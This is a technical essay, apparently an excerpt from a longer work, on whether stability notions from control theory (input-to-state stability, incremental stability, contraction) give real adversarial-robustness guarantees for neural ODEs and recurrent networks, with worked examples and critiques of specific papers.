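Robust control is the branch of control theory that studies how to keep machines working despite disturbances. It typically guarantees that a bounded disturbance has a bounded effect. In *LyaNet*, Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022) say that research on adversarial robustness studies the same kind of guarantee. If an image acts on a network's state throughout the computation, an attacker's change to the image is a bounded disturbance, so a network with this guarantee should resist it.

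Input-to-state stability (ISS) is the standard way to make "bounded effect" precise. Unlike stability of an equilibrium, it covers disturbances that never stop, and it comes with an explicit gain γ. The argument's weak point is that γ applies to the size of the whole image, not the size of the attacker's change.

### One neuron with bounded outputs

A model with a single neuron is enough to see the problem. Let x be its activity, and let two inputs act on it:

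dx/dt = −x + 2u₁·tanh(5x) + u₂.

The first input sets how strongly the neuron excites itself, and the second pushes it up or down directly. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, |x| changes at a rate of at most −|x| + 2|u₁| + |u₂|. Integrating this inequality gives

|x(t)| ≤ e^(−t)·|x(0)| + 2·max|u₁| + max|u₂|,

so the neuron is ISS with small, explicit gains. With both inputs at zero it is also as well behaved as a system can be, because the equation reduces to dx/dt = −x.

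If x(0) = 0 and u₁ = 1, the activity settles near 2 when u₂ = 0.001 and near −2 when u₂ = −0.001. Near zero, tanh(5x) is about 5x, so dx/dt ≈ 9x + u₂, and the activity moves away from zero increasingly fast in the direction of u₂ until tanh saturates.

| Time | Gap between outputs for u₂ = ±0.001 | Gap for u₂ = ±0.000001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
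| 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Both outputs stay within the ISS bound of 2.001 in magnitude throughout. But that bound allows them to differ by as much as 4.002, and their difference comes close to that. Making the perturbation a thousand times smaller only delays the separation by about 0.77 time units.

This also proves that the neuron is not incrementally ISS. Both trajectories start at the same state, so the decaying term in the definition is zero, and the gap between them would have to stay below γ(|difference in u₂|). The gap approaches 4 for every positive difference, but γ is a class K function, so it must go to zero as the difference does.

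Every classifier has a decision boundary, and inputs on either side of it are supposed to end up apart. For this neuron, if the label is the sign of x, the boundary is u₂ = 0, and an input at u₂ = 0.5 is safe from perturbations of 0.001. But ISS does not keep boundaries away from the data. If sin(1000u₂) replaces u₂ in the equation, the system is still ISS, with 1000·max|u₂| in place of max|u₂|, and the new term's magnitude never exceeds 1. The label now changes every 0.0031 units of u₂, however, so no input with u₁ = 1 has a robust radius above 0.0016.

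Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie (2025), in *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability*, make the same point with a discrete-time system in the plane. Each step shrinks the state by a factor c < 1, rotates it by an angle θ, and then adds the input. The rotation is counterclockwise if the first coordinate is zero or positive and clockwise if it is negative. Rotation preserves length, so the new length is at most c times the old one plus the length of the input, and the system is ISS. Take c = 0.9, θ = 1 radian and no input. The states (0, −1) and (−0.001, −1) start 0.001 apart but rotate in opposite directions, so after one step they are 1.5 apart.

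This map jumps along the line where the rotation changes direction, and any map with a jump separates some neighbouring points in a single step. A neural ODE with a Lipschitz f has a continuous flow map, so it cannot do this. The one-neuron model is a more relevant warning for neural networks because its f is smooth. Its amplification is finite at any fixed T, but for very small changes in u₂ around zero it is already about 900 at T = 1.

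Pfrommer and colleagues also write that ISS makes perturbed trajectories converge to the same limiting trajectory in the long run. This is true when the inputs decay to zero, because every trajectory then goes to the origin. But an image input does not decay, and with u₁ fixed at 1, the neuron's two outputs stay about 4 apart forever.

### When the bounded quantity is the loss

ISS reasoning becomes sound if the quantity it bounds is one that decides the label. LyaNet does this. The network's state z follows dz/dt = f(z, u, t), where u is the image, and in the trained models z starts at zero for every image. For a training image with label y, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues take as Lyapunov function V(z) the cross-entropy loss of the scores at z, which is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to y. Training encourages the condition

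∇V(z)·f(z, u, t) ≤ −κ·V(z)

for a chosen rate κ > 0. Where this holds, the loss on the clean image decays at least as fast as e^(−κt).

Suppose an attacker adds e to the image. The loss then changes at the rate

∇V·f(z, u + e, t) = ∇V·f(z, u, t) + ∇V·(f(z, u + e, t) − f(z, u, t)).

The first term on the right is at most −κV. The second is at most L·‖e‖, where L is the product of two Lipschitz constants, that of V with respect to the state and that of f with respect to the image. So V grows at a rate of at most −κV + L‖e‖, and integrating from 0 to T gives

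V(T) ≤ e^(−κT)·V(0) + (L/κ)·(1 − e^(−κT))·‖e‖ ≤ e^(−κT)·V(0) + (L/κ)·‖e‖.

This bound has the form of an ISS bound, with a decaying term for the starting state and a gain on the disturbance, and Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues say that ISS inspired it. Here, though, the disturbance is only the attacker's change to the image, because the clean image is part of the system. If V(T) < ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the network gives the correct class a probability above one half and therefore predicts it. The argument does not compare trajectories, so two attacked copies of the image may end far apart and still both receive label y.

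The condition also excludes the neuron's failure. With u₁ = 1, the neuron has a second equilibrium near −2. If V is the distance from the desired output of 2, then V stays at about 4 at this equilibrium, which violates the requirement that V decay at every state where V > 0.

To see how large L can be, suppose ten classes start with equal scores, so V(0) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30, with κ = 3 and T = 1. The decaying term is 0.11, which leaves 0.58 for the attack, so the label is safe if L‖e‖ is below about 1.83. For a change of 8/255 in each pixel value, a common test setting, L must be below 58 in the infinity-norm.

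Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues state the theorem for the infinity-norm but remark in the proof that any norm would work, because all norms on a finite-dimensional space are equivalent. Equivalent norms can still differ by a constant factor. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation's 2-norm can be 55 times its infinity-norm. A designer who knows only the Lipschitz constant L in the 2-norm would need L to be about 1.05 to reach the same conclusion.

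Raising κ by scaling up f shrinks the term e^(−κT)·V(0) but leaves the gain L/κ unchanged. Doubling f doubles the rate of decay, but it also doubles the effect of the perturbation on f. To reduce the gain, training has to make the flow respond less to the image relative to how fast it reduces the loss.

### What the theorem leaves to verify

The proof of the robustness theorem applies the decay condition along the attacked trajectory, which may pass through states that the clean trajectory never visits. In its basic definition, LyaNet's loss adds up violations of this condition only along the clean trajectory of each training image. A loss of zero therefore doesn't establish that the condition holds at all the states where the proof uses it.

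A two-dimensional example makes the gap concrete. Let

dp/dt = −p, dq/dt = 9q + u₂, with V = p² + q²,

and start at p = 1, q = 0. On clean data, u₂ = 0, so q stays at zero and V decays at rate 2, down to 0.14 at t = 1. A penalty along this trajectory would find no violation at all. With u₂ = 0.001, q grows to 0.90 by t = 1, and V is 0.95.

By the bound above, V's rate of change is zero or negative whenever V is at least L‖e‖/κ. V therefore never exceeds the larger of V(0) and L‖e‖/κ, so the decay condition only needs to be checked on the set of states where V is at or below that level. The Lipschitz constants must hold on the same set. If f depends on time, the decay condition must also be checked at every time up to T.

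One of LyaNet's two training methods comes closer to this. It samples random states from a region meant to contain the trajectories and penalises violations there. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues found that 500 samples per image were enough to approximate the loss in a 100-dimensional state space. But estimating an average violation is much easier than ruling out every violation. A cube in 100 dimensions has about 10³⁰ corners, and the attacker needs only one bad region that the trajectory can reach.

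The proof also uses the same V(0) for the clean and the attacked image. This is correct if the state starts at zero for every image, but the paper's general model lets the starting state depend on the image, in which case the bound would need another term.

Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues don't compute L, so they don't evaluate the bound for any image. They instead report tests against attacks, in which only one of the two training methods improved robustness.

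### Verifying a condition on a boundary

The network gives the correct label if its state starts in the region of the correct class and never leaves, even if the loss does not decay steadily. A set that no trajectory leaves is called forward invariant. By a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942, this property can be checked on the set's boundary alone, where f must never point outwards.

Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *FI-ODE*, turned this into a certificate that a computer can check. (This is not the Huang of the SONet paper.) The state of their classifier is a list of class probabilities η, which starts with equal values. A small optimisation step corrects f so that the probabilities stay non-negative and continue to add up to 1. For an image with label y, the Lyapunov function is

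V(η) = 1 − (η_y − the largest other η_i),

which is zero when class y has probability 1 and equals 1 on the decision boundary. The starting state lies on that boundary for every class. The certificate requires

∇V(η)·f(η, u) ≤ −ε·L_V·L_f for every η on the boundary,

where L_V and L_f are the same two Lipschitz constants as before. An attack of size ε can raise the left side by at most ε·L_V·L_f, so V still does not increase at the boundary, and the state stays in the closed region of class y (which includes ties, so this is not quite the same as keeping the label).

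The condition can be checked because L_f and L_V are known. The network for f uses orthogonal layers, which preserve lengths, so L_f is 1, and the formula for V gives L_V = √2. For ε = 0.141, V must therefore fall at a rate of at least 0.2 everywhere on the boundary. To cover the whole boundary, which random samples would not do, Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues construct a grid of boundary points and prove that every other boundary point lies within 1/N of a grid point in each coordinate, where N sets the density. They test the condition at the grid points and use Lipschitz constants to bound how much it can change between them.

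The method examines f one state at a time, so it needs no differential equation solver. However, the state space must be small enough to cover with a grid. The paper uses a ten-dimensional state, with one dimension per class, and leaves larger states to future work.

| Data and size of attack (2-norm) | Correct on clean images | Correct under attack | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.35% | 99.09% | 95.75% |
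| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.35% | 98.83% | 81.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |

The last column gives the share of all test images for which the condition provably holds. For about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images, the attack failed but there is no certificate. The network may be robust on some of these images, with Lipschitz bounds that are too loose to prove it, and a better attack might succeed on others.

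These guarantees are real but cover only small perturbations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74, about 12 times the certified size. A competing certificate for a related type of network reached 99% on MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.1, but it required so much computation that the test covered only 100 images.

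Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues trained comparison networks that help separate the effects of the LyaNet argument's two requirements, a Lyapunov condition and a limit on the Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, limiting the Lipschitz constant without any Lyapunov training certified 16.81% of the images. Adding LyaNet's training raised this to 41.43%. A network with LyaNet's training and better sampling, but no limit on the Lipschitz constant, was the most accurate, with 82.83% on clean images and 74.81% under attack. Its certified accuracy was still 0%, so the Lyapunov condition without a limit on the Lipschitz constant gave no guarantee for perturbed images.

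Bounded response is the right goal in an application from the same paper, where a controller has to keep a simulated segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, within a safe set around the upright position. Two runs don't need to stay close to each other, as long as the segway doesn't fall over in either. One version of the controller had a certificate of forward invariance only for the vehicle's nominal parameters. It kept all of 1,000 adversarially chosen starting states in the safe set under those parameters, but only 68.9% when an attacker could change each parameter by up to 2%. The version with a certificate that covered those changes kept 100% in both cases.

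### From one trajectory to every pair

LyaNet and FI-ODE each treat one labelled image at a time. A bound that covers all images without using their labels requires incremental ISS, which can be obtained directly from ordinary ISS.

Choose a nominal trajectory y(t) with input v(t). Let x(t) be another trajectory with input u(t), and write e = x − y for the error and w = u − v for the difference in inputs. The error follows its own equation,

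de/dt = f(y + e, v + w) − f(y, v),

which has an equilibrium at e = 0 when w = 0. If this error system is ISS, then

‖e(t)‖ ≤ β(‖e(0)‖, t) + γ(sup ‖w‖).

Substituting the definitions of e and w turns this into the formula for incremental ISS, provided the same β and γ work for every nominal trajectory. Ingalls and Sontag similarly combine two copies of a system into one and treat the difference of the states as its state, which lets them apply a general feedback theorem to incremental stability without a new proof. Pfrommer and colleagues define a version in which only one of the two trajectories has a perturbed input, as when comparing a clean image with an attacked one.

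Ordinary ISS is the case in which the nominal trajectory is the origin at rest with zero input. For the neuron, the error equation around that trajectory is the original equation, which is ISS. Around the trajectory that stays at x = 0 with u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0, the error equation is

de/dt = −e + 2(1 + w₁)·tanh(5e) + w₂.

When w = 0, the error grows at rate 9 near e = 0, so this error system is not input-to-state stable. An engineer who tested the neuron only around its resting state would miss this.

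Limiting the inputs removes it. The derivative of the neuron's f with respect to x is −1 + 10u₁/cosh²(5x), which is at most −0.5 at every state if |u₁| ≤ 0.05. Any two trajectories then satisfy

|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ e^(−t/2)·|x(0) − y(0)| + 4·max|u₁ − v₁| + 2·max|u₂ − v₂|.

A difference of 0.002 in u₂ can now separate the outputs by at most 0.004. The neuron is the same as before, so whether it is incrementally ISS depends on which inputs the designer allows.

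Even incremental ISS does not determine the shape of γ. If u₁ stays at exactly 0.1, the neuron is still incrementally ISS with respect to u₂, but the linear terms near zero cancel, leaving only a cubic one. A constant u₂ then moves the equilibrium by about (0.12·u₂)^(1/3). For u₂ = 0.000001, the shift is 0.0049, almost 5,000 times the perturbation. This shift takes thousands of time units to develop, and at T = 1 the output has moved by no more than the perturbation itself. The particular γ therefore matters more than the existence of one for a classifier that reads its output at equilibrium, but neither describes the amplification well for a classifier that stops at T = 1.

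### Recurrent networks keep the two properties apart

Researchers who model industrial plants with recurrent networks have for years treated input-to-state stability (ISS) and incremental ISS as separate properties. A recurrent network updates its state at every time step from the previous state and a new input, such as a valve setting. The most common type is the LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which uses numbers between 0 and 1, called gates, to control how much old memory it keeps and how much new content it adds.

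Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, derive one condition on the weights for each property. Let g_f, g_i and g_o be upper bounds on the three gates, which control forgetting, input and output, and let U_c be the weight matrix that carries the previous output into the new content. The network is ISS if

g_f + g_o·g_i·‖U_c‖ < 1.

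The condition for incremental ISS also contains the matrices U_f, U_i and U_o, through which the previous output affects the gates. The reason appears when one compares two copies of the network. To bound the size of the memory, it is enough that the forget gate multiplies it by at most g_f. Two copies with memories m₁ and m₂ may have different gate values g₁ and g₂, however, and

g₁m₁ − g₂m₂ = g₁(m₁ − m₂) + (g₁ − g₂)m₂.

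The second term, which is new, can be large even when m₁ = m₂. Limiting it requires a bound on how strongly the gates respond to the state. In the one-neuron model, the input u₁ acts as such a gate by multiplying a function of the state.

A network can meet the ISS condition but fail the incremental ISS condition. Suppose all three gate bounds are 0.7 and ‖U_c‖ = 0.5. The left side of the ISS condition is then 0.945, so the network is ISS. The incremental condition requires all eigenvalues of a certain 2 × 2 matrix to have absolute value below 1. If the other three matrices have norm 0.8 and the new content never exceeds 0.9, the largest absolute value is 1.47, so the network fails. This failure does not prove that trajectories separate, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Terzi and colleagues also prove that any network that meets their simplified incremental condition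 meets the simplified ISS condition.

Input-to-state stability (ISS) supports safety verification because it keeps the network's states bounded when its inputs are bounded. *LSTM Neural Networks* (2019), a paper on verification, derives only ISS. Incremental ISS supports an observer, an algorithm that estimates the network's hidden state from measurements of the plant. The observer starts from a wrong guess and must converge to the true trajectory, so it needs a property that compares two trajectories.

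The same division appears for simpler gated networks. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) has separate theorems for ISS and incremental ISS, and warns that the incremental conditions may be very conservative. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) attributes the conservatism of these conditions to worst-case bounds on norms and to Lipschitz constants that must hold everywhere. The incremental proof in *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit neural networks* (2026) again needs an extra step, which bounds the difference between two forget gates. This bound holds because the sigmoid function, which computes the gates, has a slope of at most 1/4.

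Some of the conservatism is avoidable. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) relaxes the ISS condition of Terzi and colleagues by restricting the starting states to a smaller set that trajectories do not leave, and also proves incremental ISS for LSTM networks. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) derives an ISS condition in the infinity-norm that also guarantees ISS in the 2-norm. This second result gives a better bound on the size of the state, but it does not compare two input sequences, so it could not support a claim about adversarial examples.

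Two recent papers carry the distinction over to neural ODEs with inputs. Pouladi (2026), in *Learning Stable Controlled Dynamical Systems via Input-Contraction Neural Differential Models*, trains f together with a contraction metric M(x). The first theorem compares two trajectories with the same input and proves that they converge exponentially. The second allows different inputs and adds a term proportional to the largest difference between them, which makes it an incremental ISS bound. If the eigenvalues of M lie between α₁ and α₂, the contraction rate is β/2 and L_u is the Lipschitz constant of f in the input, the gain in the second theorem is

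2·α₂·L_u/(α₁·β).

Pouladi's bound uses the ratio α₂/α₁, but the usual derivation gives its square root, so the bound is valid but loose. With α₂/α₁ = 100, β = 1 and L_u = 1, it allows a gap of 200 times the difference in inputs, while the square root gives a limit of 20 times.

Pouladi's *Adaptive Stability-Constrained Neural Differential Equations for Controlled Dynamical Systems with Unknown Inputs* (2026) derives the tighter gain and lets the metric depend on the input as well. The contraction condition then contains a term for how fast the input changes, which is zero for a still image.

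Both theorems assume that the contraction inequality holds at every state and input in the domain, but training only penalises violations at sampled points. The second paper acknowledges that finding no violations in a finite sample is not a proof. It also labels all its numerical results as placeholders for experiments that Pouladi had not yet run. The first paper reports that its model had smaller prediction errors than five others on simulated oscillators and an electric motor, and that its error grew more slowly under random input noise. Random noise rarely points in the worst direction, so these results are weak evidence of how the model would perform against an attacker who searches for that direction.

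## The case for making every pair of trajectories converge

Robustness concerns two inputs, a clean one and a perturbed one. Most of the designs discussed so far guarantee something about a single trajectory, such as where it ends or how large it can get. Supporters of contraction argue that a robustness guarantee should instead bound the distance between two trajectories. If that distance shrinks from the start for every pair of initial states, the designer doesn't need to find an equilibrium or measure its basin of attraction.

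### From the Jacobian to a bound on distance

The first section derived this bound for the 2-norm, but a more general argument works in every norm. Let x and y be two solutions of dz/dt = f(z), and let d = x − y.

1. As before, dd/dt = A(t)·d, where A(t) is the average of the Jacobian J along the segment between the two states.
2. Over a short time h, d becomes approximately (I + hA)·d, so its length grows by a factor of at most ‖I + hA‖. The relative growth rate is therefore at most (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h, which tends to the logarithmic norm μ(A) as h shrinks to zero.
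3. The logarithmic norm is convex, as Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, note, so its value for an average of matrices is at most the average of its values. If μ(J) ≤ ν at every state on the segment, then μ(A) ≤ ν.
4. Integrating from 0 to T gives

‖x(T) − y(T)‖ ≤ e^(νT)·‖x(0) − y(0)‖.

The amplification is therefore at most e^(νT). If ν is negative, the flow contracts at rate c = −ν.

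Step 3 uses the states between the two trajectories. The trajectories may never pass through these states, so the inequality has to hold throughout a convex region that no trajectory leaves.

The bound is sufficient for robustness, but it can be very loose, as the spiral showed, so a large ν does not show that a network is fragile. For the linear system dx/dt = −x + 4y, dy/dt = −y from the first section, ν is 1 in the 2-norm. The bound therefore allows an amplification of 148 at T = 5, but the true amplification is 0.135.

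### Weighted norms and overshoot

A different norm can give a better bound. Take a positive definite matrix P and measure a displacement v by √(vᵀPv). The flow contracts at rate c in this norm if PJ + JᵀP + 2cP has no positive eigenvalue at any state. The Euclidean length of v lies between √(vᵀPv) divided by the square root of P's largest eigenvalue and the same quantity divided by the square root of its smallest. Converting the bound back to Euclidean length therefore gives

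‖x(T) − y(T)‖ ≤ √κ(P)·e^(−cT)·‖x(0) − y(0)‖,

where κ(P), the condition number of P, is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. The factor √κ(P) is the overshoot that the guarantee permits before distances have to shrink.

In the norm √(x² + p²y²), the linear system has a logarithmic norm of −1 + 2/p and an overshoot factor of p. A larger p gives faster contraction but a larger overshoot factor.

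| Weight p | Logarithmic norm | Bound on amplification at T = 1 | Bound at T = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (ordinary length) | 1 | 2.72 | 148 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 2.43 | 0.33 |
| 10 | −0.8 | 4.49 | 0.18 |
| Exact amplification | | 1.56 | 0.135 |

The best weight is p = 2T, so it depends on the time T at which the network's output is read. At T = 1, the system does not contract in the best norm of this kind.

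### When the image acts throughout

If the data enter as an input u, the difference equation gains a second term. Suppose that changing the input from u to v changes f by at most ℓ·‖u − v‖. The length of d then grows at a rate of at most −c‖d‖ + ℓ‖u − v‖, and integration gives the bound that Davydov and Bullo state:

‖x(T) − y(T)‖ ≤ e^(−cT)·‖x(0) − y(0)‖ + (ℓ/c)·(1 − e^(−cT))·sup ‖u − v‖.

This is incremental ISS with an explicit gain. The long-run gain is ℓ/c, but the gain at time T is always below ℓT. With c = 0.1, for example, the gain is 0.95ℓ at T = 1 and approaches its long-run value of 10ℓ only much later.

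If distances can grow at rate ν > 0, the same integration gives a gain of ℓ·(e^(νT) − 1)/ν. For the single neuron in the previous section, ν = 9 and ℓ = 1, so the gain at T = 1 is about 900. The bound is tight here because the neuron amplifies very small changes around u₂ = 0 by almost exactly this factor.

Davydov and Bullo apply the result to the firing-rate network dx/dt = −x + Φ(Ax + Bu + b), with activation slopes between 0 and 1. The network contracts in the infinity norm if the logarithmic norm μ(A) is less than 1, at a rate of 1 − μ(A), or 1 if μ(A) is negative. Suppose A has rows (−2, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.2). The row sums that define μ(A) are −1.5 and 0.5, and μ(A) is the larger of them, 0.5. The rate is therefore also 0.5, and the equilibrium moves by at most 2‖B‖ times the change in the image. This network would fail a test that required ‖A‖ < 1, because ‖A‖ is 2.5. It meets the condition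 μ(A) < 1 because the first neuron's strong connection to itself is inhibitory.

### The objection to asymptotic stability

Zakwan and colleagues argue in Remark 1 of their 2025 paper on convolutional neural ODEs that asymptotic stability may be the wrong property for robustness. They cite a result by Rüffer and colleagues that trajectories can move arbitrarily far apart before they converge. They are responding to a paper they cite, *Stable Neural Flows* (Massaroli, Poli and colleagues, 2020), which states in its abstract that asymptotic stability leads to robustness against input perturbations.

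The basic model of Massaroli and colleagues is dx/dt = −∇E(x, u), where a neural network computes the energy E and u is the data. The starting state also depends on u. Their Proposition 1 shows that isolated minima of E with positive curvature are locally asymptotically stable, but it doesn't compare two trajectories.

The cited counterexample does not fit this basic model. For a fixed u, the Jacobian is minus the matrix of second derivatives of E. It is therefore symmetric, so the flow cannot spiral. But trajectories can still separate wherever E curves downwards. Take

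dx/dt = −50x/(1 + x²),

which descends the energy 25·ln(1 + x²). Every trajectory converges to the origin. A state at x = 10 moves inward at speed 5 and reaches x = 1 at t ≈ 1.04, where its speed is 25. Of two neighbouring states, the inner one speeds up first, so the distance between them grows fivefold by then.

Massaroli and colleagues also propose a more general model, dx/dt = A(x)·∇E, and note that it remains stable if A + Aᵀ is negative definite. This model does include spirals, such as the earlier example with dθ/dt = 100r², which has this form with E = r²/2. The objection therefore applies in full to the general model.

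A second problem, which Remark 1 does not mention, is that the energy depends on the image. Let E = (x − g(u))²/2, where u is the image and g is any function that a network can learn. For each fixed u, all trajectories approach g(u) at rate 1, so the flow is contracting as well as asymptotically stable. But two similar images can have very different values of g, and their outputs then separate. The designer therefore has to limit ℓ, the sensitivity of f to the image, in addition to ensuring contraction for each fixed image.

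### A condition on the weights

Zakwan and colleagues want to enforce contraction during training without computing Jacobians. They consider the neural ODE dx/dt = σ(Wx + b), in which the slopes of the activation function σ lie between k and K, with k > 0. Its Jacobian is DW, where D is a diagonal matrix of slopes. Their condition for contraction is that

−ρ − 2k·W_ii − K·Σ_(j≠i) (|W_ij| + |W_ji|) > 0 for every i.

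The proof uses Gershgorin's theorem, which implies that a strictly diagonally dominant symmetric matrix with a positive diagonal is positive definite. Zakwan and colleagues apply it to −ρI − DW − WᵀD, using the smallest slope in the diagonal entries and the largest in the others.

Let W have rows (−3, 1) and (0.5, −2), with slopes between 0.5 and 1. For i = 1 the condition is −ρ + 3 − 1.5 > 0, or ρ < 1.5. For i = 2 it is −ρ + 2 − 1.5 > 0, or ρ < 0.5. Both hold when ρ < 0.5.

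The matrix inequality behind this condition guarantees decay at rate ρ/2, not ρ, as the first section explained. In the example, the guaranteed rate is just under 0.25, so the amplification at T = 1 is at most about 0.78.

The true contraction rate is higher than the condition implies. Because the logarithmic norm is convex, its largest value over all slopes occurs when every slope is at one end of its range, which leaves four cases to check. The largest value among them is −0.80, which limits the amplification at T = 1 to 0.45. The condition misses most of this contraction because it assigns different slopes to entries in the same row of W, although a single slope multiplies the whole row.

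The infinity-norm avoids this problem. The row sums of DW are d₁·(−3 + 1) and d₂·(−2 + 0.5), where d₁ and d₂ are the slopes. Both sums are negative for any positive slopes, and since the slopes here are at least 0.5, the flow contracts at a rate of at least 0.75. If the slopes instead range from 0.1 to 1, as for the activation in the experiments of Zakwan and colleagues, the weight condition fails for every positive ρ, but the flow still contracts in the infinity-norm at a rate of at least 0.15.

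In those experiments, ρ was 2 and T was 0.1. The corrected guarantee limits amplification to e^(−0.1), or 0.90, so it ensures only that perturbations shrink by about a tenth. Even this requires the penalty to reach zero, which for a convolution with those slopes means that the weight at the centre of each channel's own filter must be below −10. Zakwan and colleagues also varied ρ from 0.1 to 15 and found little effect on accuracy, with or without perturbations. If the condition had held throughout, the bound on amplification would have fallen from 0.995 to 0.47 over that range. Either the trained weights did not meet the condition, or differences in contraction mattered little once the other layers had adapted.

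A remark in the same paper describes a way to guarantee the condition. After computing W, the designer subtracts enough from each diagonal entry to satisfy the inequality. Training can then set the other weights freely, and the flow contracts at every state.

### What a penalty at sampled states can prove

For a general f, Zakwan and colleagues propose a different penalty, which measures violations of the matrix inequality at the states that training images visit. They acknowledge that contraction then holds only in a neighbourhood of the sampled trajectories, which is weaker than contraction everywhere. They don't say how large the neighbourhood is, but one can estimate its size.

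Suppose μ(J) ≤ −c all along a clean trajectory, and J changes by at most H times the distance moved. When the perturbed trajectory is at distance r, the average Jacobian A between the two differs from J at the clean state by at most Hr/2. The logarithmic norm μ changes by no more than this, so μ(A) ≤ −c + Hr/2. The distance therefore shrinks whenever r < 2c/H, and a perturbed trajectory that starts within this distance never moves further from the clean one.

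The equation dz/dt = −0.05·sin(20πz), used earlier against SODEF's penalties, provides a check on the formula. At its stable equilibria (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on), c is π and H is 20π² ≈ 197, so the formula gives a radius of 0.032. The true radius is 0.05, where the neighbouring basin begins.

A penalty at sampled states can therefore support a local guarantee if the designer also bounds H. Without such a bound, training can satisfy the penalty while making the radius arbitrarily small. The inequality must also hold along the test image's trajectory, not just along those of the training images.

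### Bounding growth by changing the weights

*Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) allows mild growth of distances, on the grounds that forcing them to shrink can cost too much accuracy. For dx/dt = σ(Ax + b) with slopes between m and 1, the quantity to limit is

δ* = the largest value of μ(DA) over all allowed slope matrices D.

The amplification is then at most e^(δ*T). Given a trained matrix A and a lower target δ, the method searches for the smallest change to A that brings δ* down to δ. It measures the change by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

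The search uses two nested loops. The inner loop fixes the size of the change and searches for its best direction. At each step it finds a slope matrix D that makes the logarithmic norm large, computes the eigenvalues that exceed δ, and adjusts the direction to reduce them. The outer loop uses Newton's method to increase the size until no eigenvalue exceeds δ.

The older method of subtracting a multiple of the identity can change a matrix more than necessary. Let A be a diagonal 64 × 64 matrix with one entry of 1 and all others −1, and let δ = 0.3. The smallest sufficient change reduces the single positive entry by 0.7. Subtracting 0.7 from every diagonal entry also works, but this change has eight times the Frobenius norm and alters 63 directions that already contract.

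Because the target covers every allowed D, it would hold at all states, including those that training never visits. However, the algorithm finds only a local maximum over D. With 64 units there are 2⁶⁴ combinations of extreme slopes, and in the paper's own 3 × 3 illustration two different combinations are local maxima at the same time. The computed δ may therefore be below the true δ*. A rigorous check is available at little cost, since μ(DA) in the 2-norm can never exceed

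(1 + m)/2·μ(A) + (1 − m)/2·‖A‖.

This follows from writing D as its midpoint plus a deviation, but the resulting bound may be well above δ*.

After the search, the method freezes the modified matrix and retrains the other layers, which roughly doubles the training time. It sets the norm of the last layer to 1 and holds the norms of the earlier layers at their values after ordinary training. With T = 1, the bound for the MNIST network is e^δ·‖A₁‖, where A₁ is the layer before the flow. For colour images, three convolutional layers come before the flow, so the bound includes the product of their norms. If each had norm 3, they could amplify a perturbation by a factor of up to 27 before it reached the differential equation, whatever the value of δ.

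### Contraction by design in Hamiltonian networks

An alternative to a penalty is an architecture that contracts for every choice of trained weights. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, add damping to an energy-conserving flow:

dx/dt = (S − γI)·∇E(x).

Here S is a constant antisymmetric matrix, which rotates the gradient, and γ is the damping. The energy E contains the trained weights and a small quadratic term κ‖x‖²/2, which ensures that E curves upwards in every direction. The eigenvalues of M(x), the matrix of second derivatives of E, lie between two positive numbers c₁ and c₂.

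Their proof uses a large matrix inequality, but a shorter argument gives the same threshold for γ. The Jacobian is (S − γI)·M. If M were exactly βI, with β = (c₁ + c₂)/2, the antisymmetric part would not affect distances and the flow would contract at rate γβ. In fact M differs from βI by at most (c₂ − c₁)/2 in norm, and the norm of S − γI is √(γ² + ‖S‖²). Hence

μ(J) ≤ −γ·(c₁ + c₂)/2 + √(γ² + ‖S‖²)·(c₂ − c₁)/2.

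The right side is negative when γ > ‖S‖·(c₂ − c₁)/(2√(c₁c₂)), so the flow contracts for any weights if the damping is large enough. The required damping depends on the weights, so the training algorithm recomputes γ after each update.

Theorem 1 of the paper gives a contraction rate ε that cannot be right in general, because multiplying E by a small constant slows every trajectory but leaves ε and the condition on γ unchanged. The rate in Theorem 2 does scale with E, and the theorem's bound on the sensitivity of the output correctly includes the factor of one half that the 2025 paper omits.

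The guarantee can be weak in practice. In the MNIST experiments, κ is 0.0004 and ‖S‖ is 1. If the trained weight matrix has norm 1, γ must be about 25. Where the activation function is saturated, only the quadratic term contributes to M, so distances shrink at rate γκ = 0.01. The deepest network has 12 layers with a step size of 0.1, so T = 1.2 and these distances shrink by about 1% in total.

Where the activation is not saturated, the problem is the step size. Davydov and Bullo state that a flow contracts if and only if Euler's method contracts for some step size, but the step may have to be small. In the steepest direction of this example, distances shrink at rate 25 in the differential equation. An Euler step of 0.1 multiplies the difference between two trajectories by about 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 in that direction, so the distance grows by half in every layer. The discretised network would then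 amplify perturbations even though the differential equation contracts. With these settings, this can happen once the norm of the weight matrix exceeds about 0.93. The 2022 paper leaves discretisations that preserve contraction to future work.

The paper illustrates robustness most clearly on a toy task with six training points in the plane. With the contractive model, all six points kept their labels under perturbations of up to 0.7, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary neural ODE. The MNIST experiments tested only random noise, not attacks.

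### All the flows that never increase distances

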